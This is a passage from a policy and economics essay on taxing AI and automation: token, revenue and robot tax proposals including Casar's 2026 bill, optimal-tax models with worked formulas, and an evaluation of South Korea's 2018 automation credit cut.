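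The number of tokens a model uses has little to do with the importance of the decision it makes. A model can refuse a loan in a few tokens and use thousands to draft a brochure that an employee then rewrites. A token tax can also make human control more expensive. If an engineer asks her coding agents to explain each change before she approves it, her firm uses more tokens and bears more tax than a firm whose engineer approves the changes unread. Using a second model to check the first one's loan decisions would also increase the tax.

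Irwin and colleagues rate token taxes highly for ease of auditing, but the procedure they describe is less reassuring. The cloud company that runs the model would first compare the AI company's reported token counts with independent logs. If that failed, the AI company would pay a standard amount per run, which an independent commission would set from average use. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generated its answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods are unsolved research problems, so for now every audit would need the last resort. Meanwhile, an AI company could report a different way of splitting the same text into tokens, or leave out tokens used for hidden reasoning.

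A bank can avoid the tax entirely by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and running it on its own computers. That leaves no sale to tax and no cloud company to keep the logs. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem and suggest research on tracking advanced chips, including an international registry.

Their exemption for business customers is a larger gap if the aim is to limit delegation to AI. They define a robot tax as one that puts human and automated labor on an equal tax footing. But if an employer replaced a call-center worker with a chatbot, the chatbot would be exempt. The exemption follows *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), which distinguishes final AI services from productive investment.

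### Company revenue and Casar's bill

Revenue is easier to audit than tokens because companies already keep accounts of their sales. Yang's *Tax the Bots* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a "token tax" of 3% of revenue, which is a tax on sales despite its name. It would apply equally to a student's subscription and a lender's automated decisions, but not to a model that a bank built for its own use. A software company could also include AI in an office package and claim that customers were paying for the other software.

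Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, combines both bases in a bill he introduced with two colleagues in August 2026. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a legislation tracker's summary of the bill, an AI company would owe 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed or 3% of its receipts from AI services and certain deals with related companies, whichever was larger. Those rates would increase as unemployment rose above 5%, on a measure that includes people who have given up looking for work. The tax would start a year after the bill became law.

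In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar says that taxing the larger of two amounts, one based on token value and the other on revenue, keeps companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. At the opening rates, though, his token tax is mostly a revenue tax. A company that sold $100 million of tokens at market value would owe $2 million under the token measure or $3 million under the revenue measure. The token measure produces the larger tax only if the tokens' market value is more than one and a half times what the company earns from them, as might happen if it gave many away.

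The bill also covers some firms that run open-weight models themselves. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), such a firm would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This closes part of the gap, but a bank could say it adopted the model to make better lending decisions. A new bank could defend itself even more easily because it would have no loan officers to replace.

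The tax rate rises with unemployment, which is one kind of harm from automation, somewhat like the rising schedule that Kaplow and Shavell proposed. However, the rate does not depend on how much control people lose to AI. If displaced loan officers quickly found other jobs, the rate would stay at its minimum even if models made every loan decision in the country.

The bill was referred to two House committees on August 6 (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). PRIA lists one new cosponsor since then, Representative Ro Khanna, and no votes on the bill. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on December 1 that it was still unclear what the party's AI legislation would look like. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Casar and the sponsors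 of the rival tax bills would have to reintroduce them.

### Revenue or restraint

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers have started arguing about which tax to adopt before deciding what it should do. Many of the 2026 proposals are mainly meant to raise money. Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, describes a September bill that would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits. Steyer wanted a fund to pay for jobs.

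Sanders's plan for a public wealth fund goes furthest in this direction. It would impose a one-time tax of half their equity on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The tax wouldn't make each further automated decision more expensive. It would also make the government a half-owner of companies that earn more when their customers delegate more.

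Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona separates the two aims more clearly in his October plan. KJZZ's *Arizona's Sen. Gallego unveils economic plan aimed at wage stagnation* (2026) reports a 10% tax on data centers to support community investment and a "robot tax", with no stated rate, on companies that automate their work. Gallego told the station he didn't want a tax system that encouraged automation. *Сенатор от Аризоны пообещал налог на роботов, дата-центры и ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that the 10% tax is on data centers' revenue, that the robot tax is meant to deter layoffs, and that Gallego would consider a token tax. The proceeds would pay for a public works program.

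In his August essay, Gates argues for taxing tokens and robots, both to "slow the rush away from human labor a little" and to pay for retraining and better social protection. He gives no rate in the passages that Pringle quotes. He wants to spare uses that make medicine and education cheaper, but a tax office could not identify those uses from a token count alone. TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* (2026) reports that he would go further than a tax for some jobs and reserve them for people.

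Rep. Greg Casar also has both aims. In an op-ed on his office's website, he writes that an AI tax should "slow down job loss" and fund a jobs program. The rates in his bill are much better suited to funding the program than to slowing job loss. Suppose the bank from the earlier example pays its AI supplier $10,000 for each percentage point of applications it delegates, and its private value of 100 − d, in thousands of dollars, is net of that payment. If the supplier passes on the whole 3% tax, each point costs the bank another $300. The bank then delegates 99.7% of its applications instead of 100%, and the government collects about $30,000. At 10%, the rate Irwin and colleagues use as an example, the bank would still delegate 99% if the tax applied to it. Reducing delegation to 60% would require a tax of 400% of the supplier's pre-tax price.

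A bank whose applications were all similar might react more strongly. But at any given rate, a tax raises a lot of revenue only if a lot of delegation remains. Supporters of Casar's bill see this as an advantage. Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* quotes his argument that revenue would grow with AI use and the layoffs it causes.

When the tax is low, a government can raise it to both increase revenue and reduce delegation. Tax revenue from the bank peaks at $50,000 per point, which corresponds to 500% of its AI bill. Raising the tax beyond that reduces revenue along with delegation. Casar would put all the proceeds into the trust fund for his jobs program, so a later Congress that wanted to restrain AI beyond that point would have to find other money for the jobs.

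## How high should an automation tax be, if there is one at all?

The right rate for an automation tax depends on what the tax is for. Economists have calculated optimal rates for several purposes, usually starting from a theorem that implies a rate of zero.

### The case for leaving machines untaxed

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government should not tax the goods firms use to make other goods, even when all its other taxes discourage useful activity. Robots, software and computing power are goods of this type.

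Suppose a loan officer can assess an application for $30 and a model can do it for $20. A tax of $15 on each assessment by the model raises its cost to $35, so the bank keeps the officer. The government collects nothing, and each assessment uses $10 more in resources than it needs to. The officers benefit, but the government could help them more cheaply by letting the bank use the model and supporting them out of taxes on income or consumption, since there would be an extra $10 per application to share.

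The economist Brian Albrecht applies the theorem to AI in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026). Computing power goes into drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it raises costs in all of those fields. Albrecht borrows Korinek and Lockwood's comparison of such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. He prefers a broad consumption tax because it doesn't require the tax office to know whether a person or a machine made the product.

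The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the government has enough separate taxes to influence every relative price, which includes taxing different kinds of workers at different rates even when they earn the same income. Real income taxes depend on what people earn, not on their occupation. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that machines should still go untaxed under an ordinary income tax if different kinds of workers are perfect substitutes. In 1999 Naito showed that this conclusion can fail if workers aren't perfect substitutes.

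Diamond and Mirrlees's model also leaves out harm to third parties. If burning coal makes the neighbors ill, a Pigouvian tax on it makes the economy more efficient, even though coal is an input. An automation tax can therefore be justified in at least two ways: it may reduce wage inequality that income taxes can't reduce efficiently, or it may correct a harm that firms ignore.

### Taxing robots to narrow the wage gap

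*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) takes the first approach. In its model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, so cheaper robots widen the gap between the two groups. The government wants to transfer money to routine workers, but it can observe only people's incomes, not their abilities or hours worked.

Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour and non-routine workers $50. A routine worker needs 40 hours to earn $800 a week, while a non-routine worker needs only 16. If the government is very generous to people earning $800 a week, some non-routine workers will cut their hours to qualify. Suppose a robot tax then moves the two wages to $21 and $48. The routine worker earns $840 in 40 hours, and a non-routine worker needs 17.5 hours to match that. Cutting hours is now less tempting, so the government can be more generous. Setting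 the optimal tax means weighing this benefit against the waste from using too few robots.

The December 2020 revision of Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), the working paper behind the article, gives an optimal robot tax of 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the decade from 2028 and 0.6% in the decade from 2038. The effective American tax rate on robots was 1.8% after the 2017 tax reform. The optimal rate drops to zero once today's routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, have retired. Generous support for routine workers would discourage later generations, who can still choose their occupation, from learning other skills.

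A government might not stick to this schedule. In each later decade, it would be tempted to keep the tax to help workers who had already made their choices. The model also doesn't support Gates's argument that a robot tax should make up for lost payroll taxes, because automation in the model increases total tax revenue.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, rely on the same mechanism but need to know less about how robots are used. What matters is how much one more robot widens the gaps between workers' wages. If people's willingness to work doesn't depend on how rich they are, their formula for the optimal tax t simplifies to

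t = ∫ r(z) · [x(z)/R] · [ε(z)/(1 + ε(z))] · g(z) dz

Here z is a position in the wage distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. At that position, r is the income tax rate on the next dollar earned, x is earnings, and ε is how strongly hours respond to wages. R is total spending on robots, and g is the percentage by which the wage gap between neighboring positions widens when there are 1% more robots.

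To derive the formula, Costinot and Werning imagine a government that slightly reduces the number of robots and adjusts income taxes so that people at every point in the distribution are as well off as before. Only government revenue changes. The government loses some robot tax revenue but gains income tax revenue, because people work more when wage gaps are narrower. At the optimal robot tax rate, the loss equals the gain. For example, if r is 30%, ε is 0.5 for everyone, total earnings are 200 times robot spending, and 1% more robots widen wage gaps by 0.002%, the optimal tax is 0.3 × 200 × ⅓ × 0.002, or 4%.

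The April 2022 version of the paper uses evidence on industrial robots in the United States to estimate a tax of 3.78% to 6.42%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), MIT's account of the journal article, gives a range of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Both ranges are low, and Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

Costinot and Werning also find that the optimal tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality keeps rising. Costinot explains that one more robot makes less difference to inequality in an economy that already has many.

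The sign of the tax depends on whose wages the machine reduces. The evidence here concerns industrial robots, which widened wage gaps. If AI lowered every wage by the same percentage, the formula would give a tax of zero. If it mainly lowered the pay of engineers and other high earners, g would be negative and the formula would give a subsidy.

Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, finds a case for a subsidy while robots are expensive, but a tax becomes optimal as they get cheaper. In the earlier working paper, Thuemmel (2018), the optimal tax was small from the start and became negligible as robot prices fell. Whether the optimal tax rises or falls over time therefore depends on the details of the model, partly because routine workers tend to be in the middle of the wage distribution. Raising their pay narrows the gap above them but can widen the gap below.

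More importantly, Thuemmel finds that a government can get most of the available benefit by reforming the income tax, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. Costinot and Werning similarly conclude that in countries whose income taxes are far from ideal, a large tax or subsidy on machines might be optimal, but the improvement would be minimal compared with fixing the income tax.

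### Does the tax code already favor machines?

Even a low optimal tax on machines could be higher than the current one. In the model with routine workers, the optimal rate for the first decade is 3.3 percentage points above the existing rate. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2020 that the American tax code favors automation. Albrecht cites a comparison by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford in which a company with 1,000 workers pays more total tax, including payroll taxes, than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines.

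*They Took Our Jobs!*, an Illinois Law Review article on robot taxes, traces the difference in how taxes treat workers and machines to the employer's 7.65% payroll tax on wages and to deductions for equipment and other business expenses. The payroll tax clearly favors machines, but employers deduct wages too, so the deductions favor machines only when a company can deduct the cost of equipment faster than it loses value.

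A government can remove this advantage by cutting payroll taxes or slowing deductions for equipment. Albrecht, who opposes a compute tax, would also correct the imbalance before adding one. But a government that wants to limit delegation would have to go further, because the loan model that costs $20 would still replace the $30 officer under a neutral tax code.

### When layoffs cost other firms their customers

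Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas get much higher rates because their tax corrects an external harm, the consumer spending that disappears when firms lay off workers. Let w be the wage for a task and c the cost of having AI do it, so that a firm saves s = w − c by automating. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace a share η of lost wages. Each automated task therefore removes spending of

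ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

As before, N firms share this loss equally, and k is the rate at which tasks get harder to automate. A tax of τ per automated task reduces a firm's saving from s to s − τ, so the share a of its tasks that it automates becomes

a = (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k

The tax that brings this down to (s − ℓ)/k, the share that maximizes the firms' combined profit, is

τ* = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Each firm already bears ℓ/N of the loss, so the tax only has to cover the part that falls on its rivals.

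For example, if the wage is 20 per task and AI costs 10, then s = 10. If workers spend half their income in the industry and 40% of lost wages are replaced, ℓ is 6. With ten firms and k = 12, each firm automates 78% of its tasks without a tax. The corrective tax of 5.4 reduces this to 33%. The table shows the results per task.

| | No automation | No tax | Tax of 5.4, kept by the government | Tax of 5.4, returned to firms |
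|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share automated | 0% | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Change in profit | 0 | −0.55 | −1.13 | +0.67 |
| Workers' income | 20 | 10.6 | 16 | 16 |

Without the tax, firms end up with lower profits than if AI had never arrived, even though each made the best choice for itself. The tax makes firms better off only if they get the money back. If the government keeps it, firms lose more to the tax than they lost by automating too much, so they would have good reason to oppose it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the revenue on displaced workers, especially on retraining.

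Voluntary restraint doesn't achieve much in this example. If five of the ten firms formed a pact to maximize their joint profit, they would automate 58% of their tasks while the other five stayed at 78%, and each member could do better by leaving. Profit-sharing helps even less. If every firm gave all its profits to its workers, automation would fall only to 74%, because most of the spending lost through a layoff would still have gone to other firms. A universal basic income adds the same amount to spending regardless of automation, so it doesn't change how much firms choose to automate.

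The tax of 5.4 is 54% of what the firm pays for AI. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's own illustration, where AI costs 30% of the wage, the tax would be 35% of the wage, which is more than the AI costs. The rate should fall as displaced workers find new jobs. If η rose from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example, the tax would drop from 5.4 to 1.8, and if displaced workers found better-paid jobs than before, the right policy would be a subsidy. The tax should be higher if AI is more productive, because each firm then also automates to take customers from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when all firms do the same.

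One reason to doubt such high rates is that some of the loss in the table is a transfer from firms to their customers. In the basic model, total output is the same whether people or AI do the work, so the lost spending lowers prices but not output, and customers get the same goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave this gain out because they measure only profits and wages in money terms, and they concede the point for the version in which AI raises output.

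The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. In the example, the harm would vanish if they spent 60% there, though that is a larger share than workers spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modeling a single industry understates the problem, since laid-off workers buy less from every industry. They don't claim that the harm has already appeared. It would show up as falling profits during mass layoffs, and they say displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale.

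### Which machines, and how much harm?

The most common objection to an automation tax is that nobody can define what it would tax. Albrecht asks whether a compute tax would cover a chip that renders a video game or a phone that corrects spelling. According to *They Took Our Jobs!*, the 2017 European proposal's definition of a robot included having a "physical support", which would leave out software such as a bank's lending model.

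Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a rough measure is good enough. A tax office can demand payroll records and audit what companies buy, and the loss from an error grows with the square of the error. In the example, a tax of 2.7, half the correct rate, would still recover three quarters of the profit that firms lose by automating too much. This answers uncertainty about the rate well, but it's less convincing if the tax covers the wrong machines, because a company can then switch to an untaxed one. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on some measurable activity avoids having to define AI, but such an activity, like electricity use, may have little to do with delegation. South Korea avoided the problem by reducing a credit that companies had to claim for themselves.

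Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, has objected that robot taxes single out one labor-saving technology arbitrarily. Thuemmel finds almost nothing to gain from treating robots differently from other equipment, which supports Summers as far as inequality is concerned. Guerreiro and his coauthors avoid this objection by defining "robot" as any input that replaces routine workers and helps other workers. A tax meant to protect human control would need a different dividing line. A kiosk that prints boarding passes and a model that refuses loans may each replace one employee, but only the model makes decisions that someone might need to reverse.

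*They Took Our Jobs!* also argues that a Pigouvian tax works only if the government can estimate the harm in advance and the harm is similar across the people who pay. Carbon emissions meet these conditions, but the article groups automation with alcohol, which doesn't meet them because most drinkers never drive drunk. This objection is serious when the firms that automate most may also do unusually much or unusually little harm per task. Kang found that when the government doesn't know which is true, a ceiling has a better worst case than a tax.

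The article is less persuasive when it says that the tax fails if employers pass it on to their customers. With a $15 tax, the model costs the bank $35 and the officer costs $30, so the bank saves money by choosing the officer even if customers would end up paying the tax.

### Productivity and moving abroad

Critics also expect an automation tax to slow growth. *All Automation Is Good Automation*, from the think tank ITIF, calls productivity growth the most important factor in an economy and urges South Korea to expand its tax incentives for automation. It recommends letting companies decide which jobs to automate and helping workers who lose their jobs with income support and retraining. The legal scholar Orly Mazur has raised a similar concern about the tax's effect on innovation.

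ITIF is right that a tax sacrifices output if the only losers are workers whom the government can compensate. But its conclusion doesn't follow if automation harms others in ways that companies ignore. In the earlier bank example, limiting delegation to 60% cost the bank less than the harm it prevented.

Companies may also ignore the benefits that their delegation brings to others. Albrecht suggests that firms learn from one another's AI projects, and that cheaper computing makes inventions possible in other industries, as electricity did. These benefits could even justify a subsidy, although he doubts that anyone can measure them well enough to design one. They should at least reduce the tax. If each delegated point did $40,000 of harm but brought other firms $15,000 of benefits, the right tax would be $25,000 per point.

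Relocation is a bigger practical problem. Albrecht predicts that an American compute tax would send training runs to Canada or the Gulf states. Faivre and Cen expect AI companies to look for places with low taxes on electricity and water. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation offshore. They suggest international coordination or border adjustments like those in carbon policy, which charge imports the same tax as domestic products.

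How much automated work moves abroad depends on what the government taxes. Companies can easily avoid a tax on domestic computing power by using foreign data centers. A tax on each automated decision about an American loan applicant would apply wherever the model ran, because the applicant and the lender would still be in the United States. Software is harder to tax in this way. A foreign company could write it with untaxed coding agents and sell the finished program in the United States. To apply a border adjustment, customs officials would have to know how much of the code AI wrote.

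If some relocation is unavoidable, the best tax is lower. If one of every four points of delegation that the tax drives out of the domestic system moves abroad and does the same harm to people at home, each point driven out prevents an average of $30,000 of harm instead of $40,000. The last point driven out costs the bank an amount equal to the tax, in either lost value or moving expenses, so the best tax is $30,000. The best tax is above zero even with substantial relocation, as long as it prevents some harm.

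### Would a tax on profits do better?

A tax on profits might work for raising money, since it doesn't need a definition of a robot and also reaches companies that grow rich from AI without laying anyone off. But in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, it does nothing to limit automation.

Economists also disagree about taxing capital more generally. Albrecht cites a result by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd that capital should go untaxed in the long run. He argues that investors who can easily move their money avoid such a tax, so workers end up paying it through lower wages. That argument also applies to an automation tax on data centers, but it is weaker against a small tax meant to discourage particular uses of AI.

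Albrecht's preferred consumption tax has the same limitation as a profit tax. If a borrower pays the same tax on a loan whether an officer or a model approved it, the tax gives the bank no reason to choose the officer. This neutrality is an advantage in a tax meant for revenue, but it does not help a government that wants people to keep making some decisions.

### Adding control to the calculation

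None of the four models includes lost human control as a harm. Three are about wage inequality, and the fourth is about consumer spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive to encourage as AI gets more reliable, but their model has no overseers. Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among AI's external harms but don't put a price on it.

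It is easy to add such a harm to the formula. If each automated task also does h of damage to human control, the corrective tax becomes

τ* = ℓ(1 − 1/N) + h

In the example, with h = 2, the tax rises from 5.4 to 7.4 and automation falls from 33% to 17%. A monopolist would owe 2 per task, compared with nothing in the original model. But h is hard to estimate. Economists can estimate ℓ from records of wages and spending, but they have no comparable figures for lost control.

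Adding h to a rate from the wage models would be just as speculative, and the two parts could have opposite signs. An AI system that replaced highly paid doctors might narrow the wage gap, which would favor a subsidy, but also leave patients with nobody who could challenge its diagnoses. The two parts could also move in opposite directions over time. In Guerreiro and his coauthors' model, the case for a tax ends when today's routine workers retire. The same retirements could make a limit more urgent for keeping human control, because those workers may be the last people who know how to do the job when the AI system fails.

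## What happened when South Korea cut its automation tax credit?

Economists who calculate an optimal automation tax have to assume how strongly firms would respond to it, because real taxes have provided very little evidence. The closest test was in South Korea, which made automation slightly more expensive for larger companies in 2018 by cutting a tax credit. Robot purchases then fell far more than expected from the price change.

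### A smaller subsidy

South Korea introduced a tax credit for productivity-enhancing equipment in 2002, according to *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026). It covered industrial robots as well as computer-controlled machine tools, automatic warehouses, chip-making equipment and software for managing orders. A company subtracted a percentage of the purchase price from its corporate tax bill and could deduct depreciation on the equipment as usual. If it owed too little tax to use the whole credit, it could carry the rest forward for up to five years.

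The credit was due to expire at the end of 2017. In August of that year, President Moon Jae-in's new government proposed extending it to the end of 2019 but lowering the rates by up to two percentage points, as Yoon (2017) reported in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*. For fiscal years after December 31, 2017, the credit fell from 5% to 3% for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, while small firms kept their 7%. A small firm that belonged to a large business group didn't count as small, so it got the lower rates too.

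Two years after the cut took effect, the government reversed part of it. Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020) lists temporary increases for investments made in 2020 and 2021, which the table includes.

| Firm size | 2017 | 2018–19 | 2020 | 2021 (as scheduled in 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Large | 3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

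Medium-sized firms were therefore back at their old rate by 2020. This version of the credit was due to expire at the end of 2021. By 2024, Article 24 of the special tax law, which had contained the automation credit, instead covered an "integrated" investment tax credit with special rates for technologies the government considers strategic (KPMG's *Korea Tax Brief*, 2024). An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2025) rejects both robot taxes and token taxes, and proposes a credit of 10% for ordinary firms of every size and 25% for strategic technologies.

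The 2017 proposal came six months after Bill Gates called for a tax on robots, and the press connected the two. Tech Wire Asia's *South Korea first in world to adopt 'robot tax'* acknowledged in its text that the measure hardly qualified as a tax. Robohub's *South Korea introduces world's first robot tax* repeated The Telegraph's more careful wording, "what is being called the world's first tax on robots". An industry source told Yoon that the measure was not a direct tax on robots but could be seen as a similar policy.

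Both descriptions are partly right. No Korean company paid a charge for buying a robot, and even a large one still got 1% of the price back. If the government had done nothing, the credit would have ended. But for a company that expected the old credit to continue, losing two percentage points of subsidy raised the price of its next robot as much as a small tax would have. A medium-sized company that spent $100,000 on equipment received $3,000 instead of $5,000.

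Some later accounts get the rates wrong. In a commentary on the reform, ITIF says the credit for large firms went from 7% to 3%, which combines the rate for small firms before the reform with the rate for medium-sized firms after it. That would make the cut four percentage points instead of two. The preface to Braun's dissertation describes a reduction "by 2%", meaning two percentage points, which was two thirds of the credit for large firms.

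### Fewer robots than in Japan

Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) use the reform as a natural experiment in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*. They combine the International Federation of Robotics' annual counts of new robots by industry with the accounts of individual Korean companies from 2014 to 2021. The study is also the first chapter of Braun's dissertation, which gives the results in full.

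The main analysis compares each Korean industry with the same industry in Japan, before and after the start of 2018. This removes changes that affect both countries equally, such as carmakers buying more robots because demand for cars has risen worldwide. By this comparison, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots than they would have if they had followed their Japanese counterparts, though the chapter's introduction gives 28%. A second calculation, which estimates the fall in the number of robots, gives 547 fewer per industry per year, but that result isn't statistically significant.

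Holtmann and colleagues also compare Korean industries and find that those where a larger share of firms lost part of the credit cut their robot purchases more. Each additional percentage point of affected firms was associated with 33 fewer robots bought a year, or about 4% of the average before the reform.

The company accounts don't record robots, so the next test uses investment in all fixed assets, including software. Holtmann and colleagues match affected firms with unaffected small firms of similar age, assets, payroll and earlier investment in the same industry. Relative to that group, the affected firms' investment fell by almost 3 percentage points of total assets, which is nearly half the 6% of assets that the average firm in the sample invested in a year.

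Nearly all of the decline came from firms that probably had difficulty raising money. Holtmann and colleagues identify them with an index on which young, small firms score as financially constrained. Investment by the affected firms dropped by 5 to 5.5 points in this half of the sample and didn't change measurably in the other half.

According to the study's abstract, affected firms hired more people, but the full results are weaker. Across all firms, employment rose by about 2%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Among unconstrained firms it rose by about 4%, while payrolls grew by only about 1%, also indistinguishable from zero. Braun and her coauthors infer that these firms mostly hired lower-paid workers, and conclude that people and robots were substitutes, at least in companies that could afford to reorganize. However, the employment estimate for constrained firms was also about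 2%, and the margins of error are wide enough that the two groups may not have differed.

The unconstrained firms also did better afterwards, with sales rising by about 6% and operating profit by about 19% compared with unaffected firms. Holtmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the old credit had led them to buy automation that wasn't worth its price. That would be a good reason to cut the credit whatever one thinks of robots, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody observed which machines these firms stopped buying, and their total investment stayed the same. The study also uses the reform as a statistical instrument to try to trace the gains to the change in investment, but this fails for the unconstrained firms because the reform barely changed their investment. The usual test of an instrument's strength gives 0.19, where researchers normally want at least 10.

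*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*, a separate study of Korean manufacturers, offers some support for the overinvestment explanation. It finds that robots tend to reduce both jobs and pay. It suggests this is because Korean firms often automate to save on labor costs rather than to become more productive, and because returns have diminished in industries that automated long ago. Braun and her coauthors accept that the overinvestment may be specific to a country with so many robots.

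*The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (2024), by Quach with Dongik Kang and Jung Hyuk Lee, is a second study of the reform. It relies mainly on the revenue thresholds that separate firm sizes, whereas in the first study a firm's membership in a business group often determines whether it was affected. According to Braun's summary, the second study also finds fewer robots and some shift toward labor. In firms with revenues between 50 and 200 billion won, employment rose by about 3.8% and earnings per worker fell. These results closely match those for unconstrained firms in the first study. The agreement suggests that the findings don't depend heavily on which firms are compared. It is weaker evidence that the tax credit cut caused the changes, because anything else that happened to larger Korean companies in 2018 could affect both studies.

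### Could a 2% price rise do this?

After the credit, a $100 machine cost a medium-sized firm $95 in 2017 and $97 in 2018. For a large firm the cost went from $97 to $99. Either way the price rose by about 2.1%. Economists measure the response to a price by its elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in purchases for each 1% change in price. For large changes it is more accurate to use logarithms. If the whole 30% fall was a response to the credit, the elasticity for a medium-sized firm is

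ln(0.698) / ln(97/95) = −0.360 / 0.0208 ≈ −17

Here 0.698 is the share of installations that remained. At that elasticity, a 10% tax on robots would eliminate about four fifths of purchases.

It is hard to believe that price alone caused this. The average robot made in Korea cost about $22,000, so the reform took away around $440 per robot. A manufacturer that expects a robot to replace part of its wage bill for years would rarely cancel the order over $440. The elasticity must also have been higher among the firms that used the credit. Quach and his coauthors found from tax returns that only about 5% of small firms and almost 25% of large ones claimed it. If the claimants bought half of all robots and other firms didn't change their purchases, the claimants would have had to cut theirs by about 60%.

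The other results raise the same doubt. In the comparison within Korea, installations in the industries with the most affected firms fell 76% relative to installations in the industries with the fewest. The price alone could explain that only if the elasticity were about 70. The drop in investment is also out of proportion to the money involved. If a firm invests 6% of its assets and all of it qualifies for the credit, losing two percentage points of credit costs it 0.12% of its assets. The affected firms cut their investment by more than twenty times that amount. A shortage of cash could make a firm react strongly to a small loss, but hardly this strongly.

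But investment often responds strongly to taxes. Braun and her coauthors cite a study in which the end of a 40% bonus depreciation reduced investment by 17% to 20%. At the tax and interest rates they use for Korea, that bonus would be worth about 1.8% of the purchase price, roughly the size of the Korean cut. Moon's *Capital Gains Taxes and Real Corporate Investment* finds that Korean firms whose capital gains tax rate fell in 2014 then invested about 40% more than other firms. A response of 30% is therefore high but not unprecedented.

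The 30% estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 50%. At the low end of that range, the elasticity is 1.7, which would not be surprising.

Several other events could account for part of the fall. The credit cut was part of a larger policy change after the impeachment of the previous president in March 2017. The new government also reduced research credits for large firms, lowered the credit for safety equipment by two points and raised several taxes. In 2018 the corporate tax rate changed for companies with very high profits. Holtmann and colleagues therefore exclude those companies from the firm-level tests, but their robots are still in the industry counts. They acknowledge that the reform probably changed what companies expected of future policy. If managers saw it as the first of several measures against automation, they were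 reacting to an expected cost larger than 2%.

The timing doesn't fit a price response very well either. Robot installations in Korea were already falling in 2017, when every firm could still claim the old credit. Companies that learned of the cut that August had a reason to buy early, which should have raised installations that year. Installations also stayed low relative to Japan even after medium-sized firms got their 5% rate back in 2020.

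The comparison between Korean firms has the opposite problem in those years, because the credit for small firms rose from 7% to 10%. Some of the investment gap in 2020 and 2021 may therefore exist because small firms invested more, rather than because larger firms invested less. Holtmann and colleagues treat 2018 to 2021 as a single period after the reform. They get similar results when they repeat the firm-level tests without 2020 to rule out an effect of the pandemic, but those tests still include 2021.

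The electronics industry is another possible explanation. Electronics and car companies buy a large share of Korea's robots, and electronics companies tend to buy them in waves, when they build new plants. The comparison with Japan removes the effect of a slump that hits both countries' electronics industries equally, but not of one that is worse in Korea, which depends more on memory chips and displays. A pause between two rounds of plant construction in Korea would therefore look like an effect of cutting the tax credit.

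Japan is an imperfect control in other ways. Holtmann and colleagues chose it partly for its similarly high density of robots. But by their own figures, Korea had 1,000 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2021 and Japan had 399, so Korean factories may have had fewer jobs left to automate. Installations in Japan also vary a good deal from year to year, and an unusually strong year there makes Korea's fall look larger.

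The cut probably reduced automation. Two studies that divide firms differently both find this, and Korean and Japanese industries had followed similar trends before 2018. The size of the effect is much less certain. An elasticity of 17 suggests that other causes contributed, rather than that robot buyers are so sensitive to price.

### What a regulator could have known

Suppose Korean officials had wanted 10% fewer robot installations and nothing else had changed that year. If the elasticity was 17, they needed to raise the net price by 0.6%. If it was 1, they needed to raise it by 11%. Abolishing the credit would have raised the price by only 3% to 5% for the firms concerned, so an 11% increase would have required an actual tax. Nobody in 2017 had the evidence to choose between these elasticities, and four years of later data have not shown which is right.

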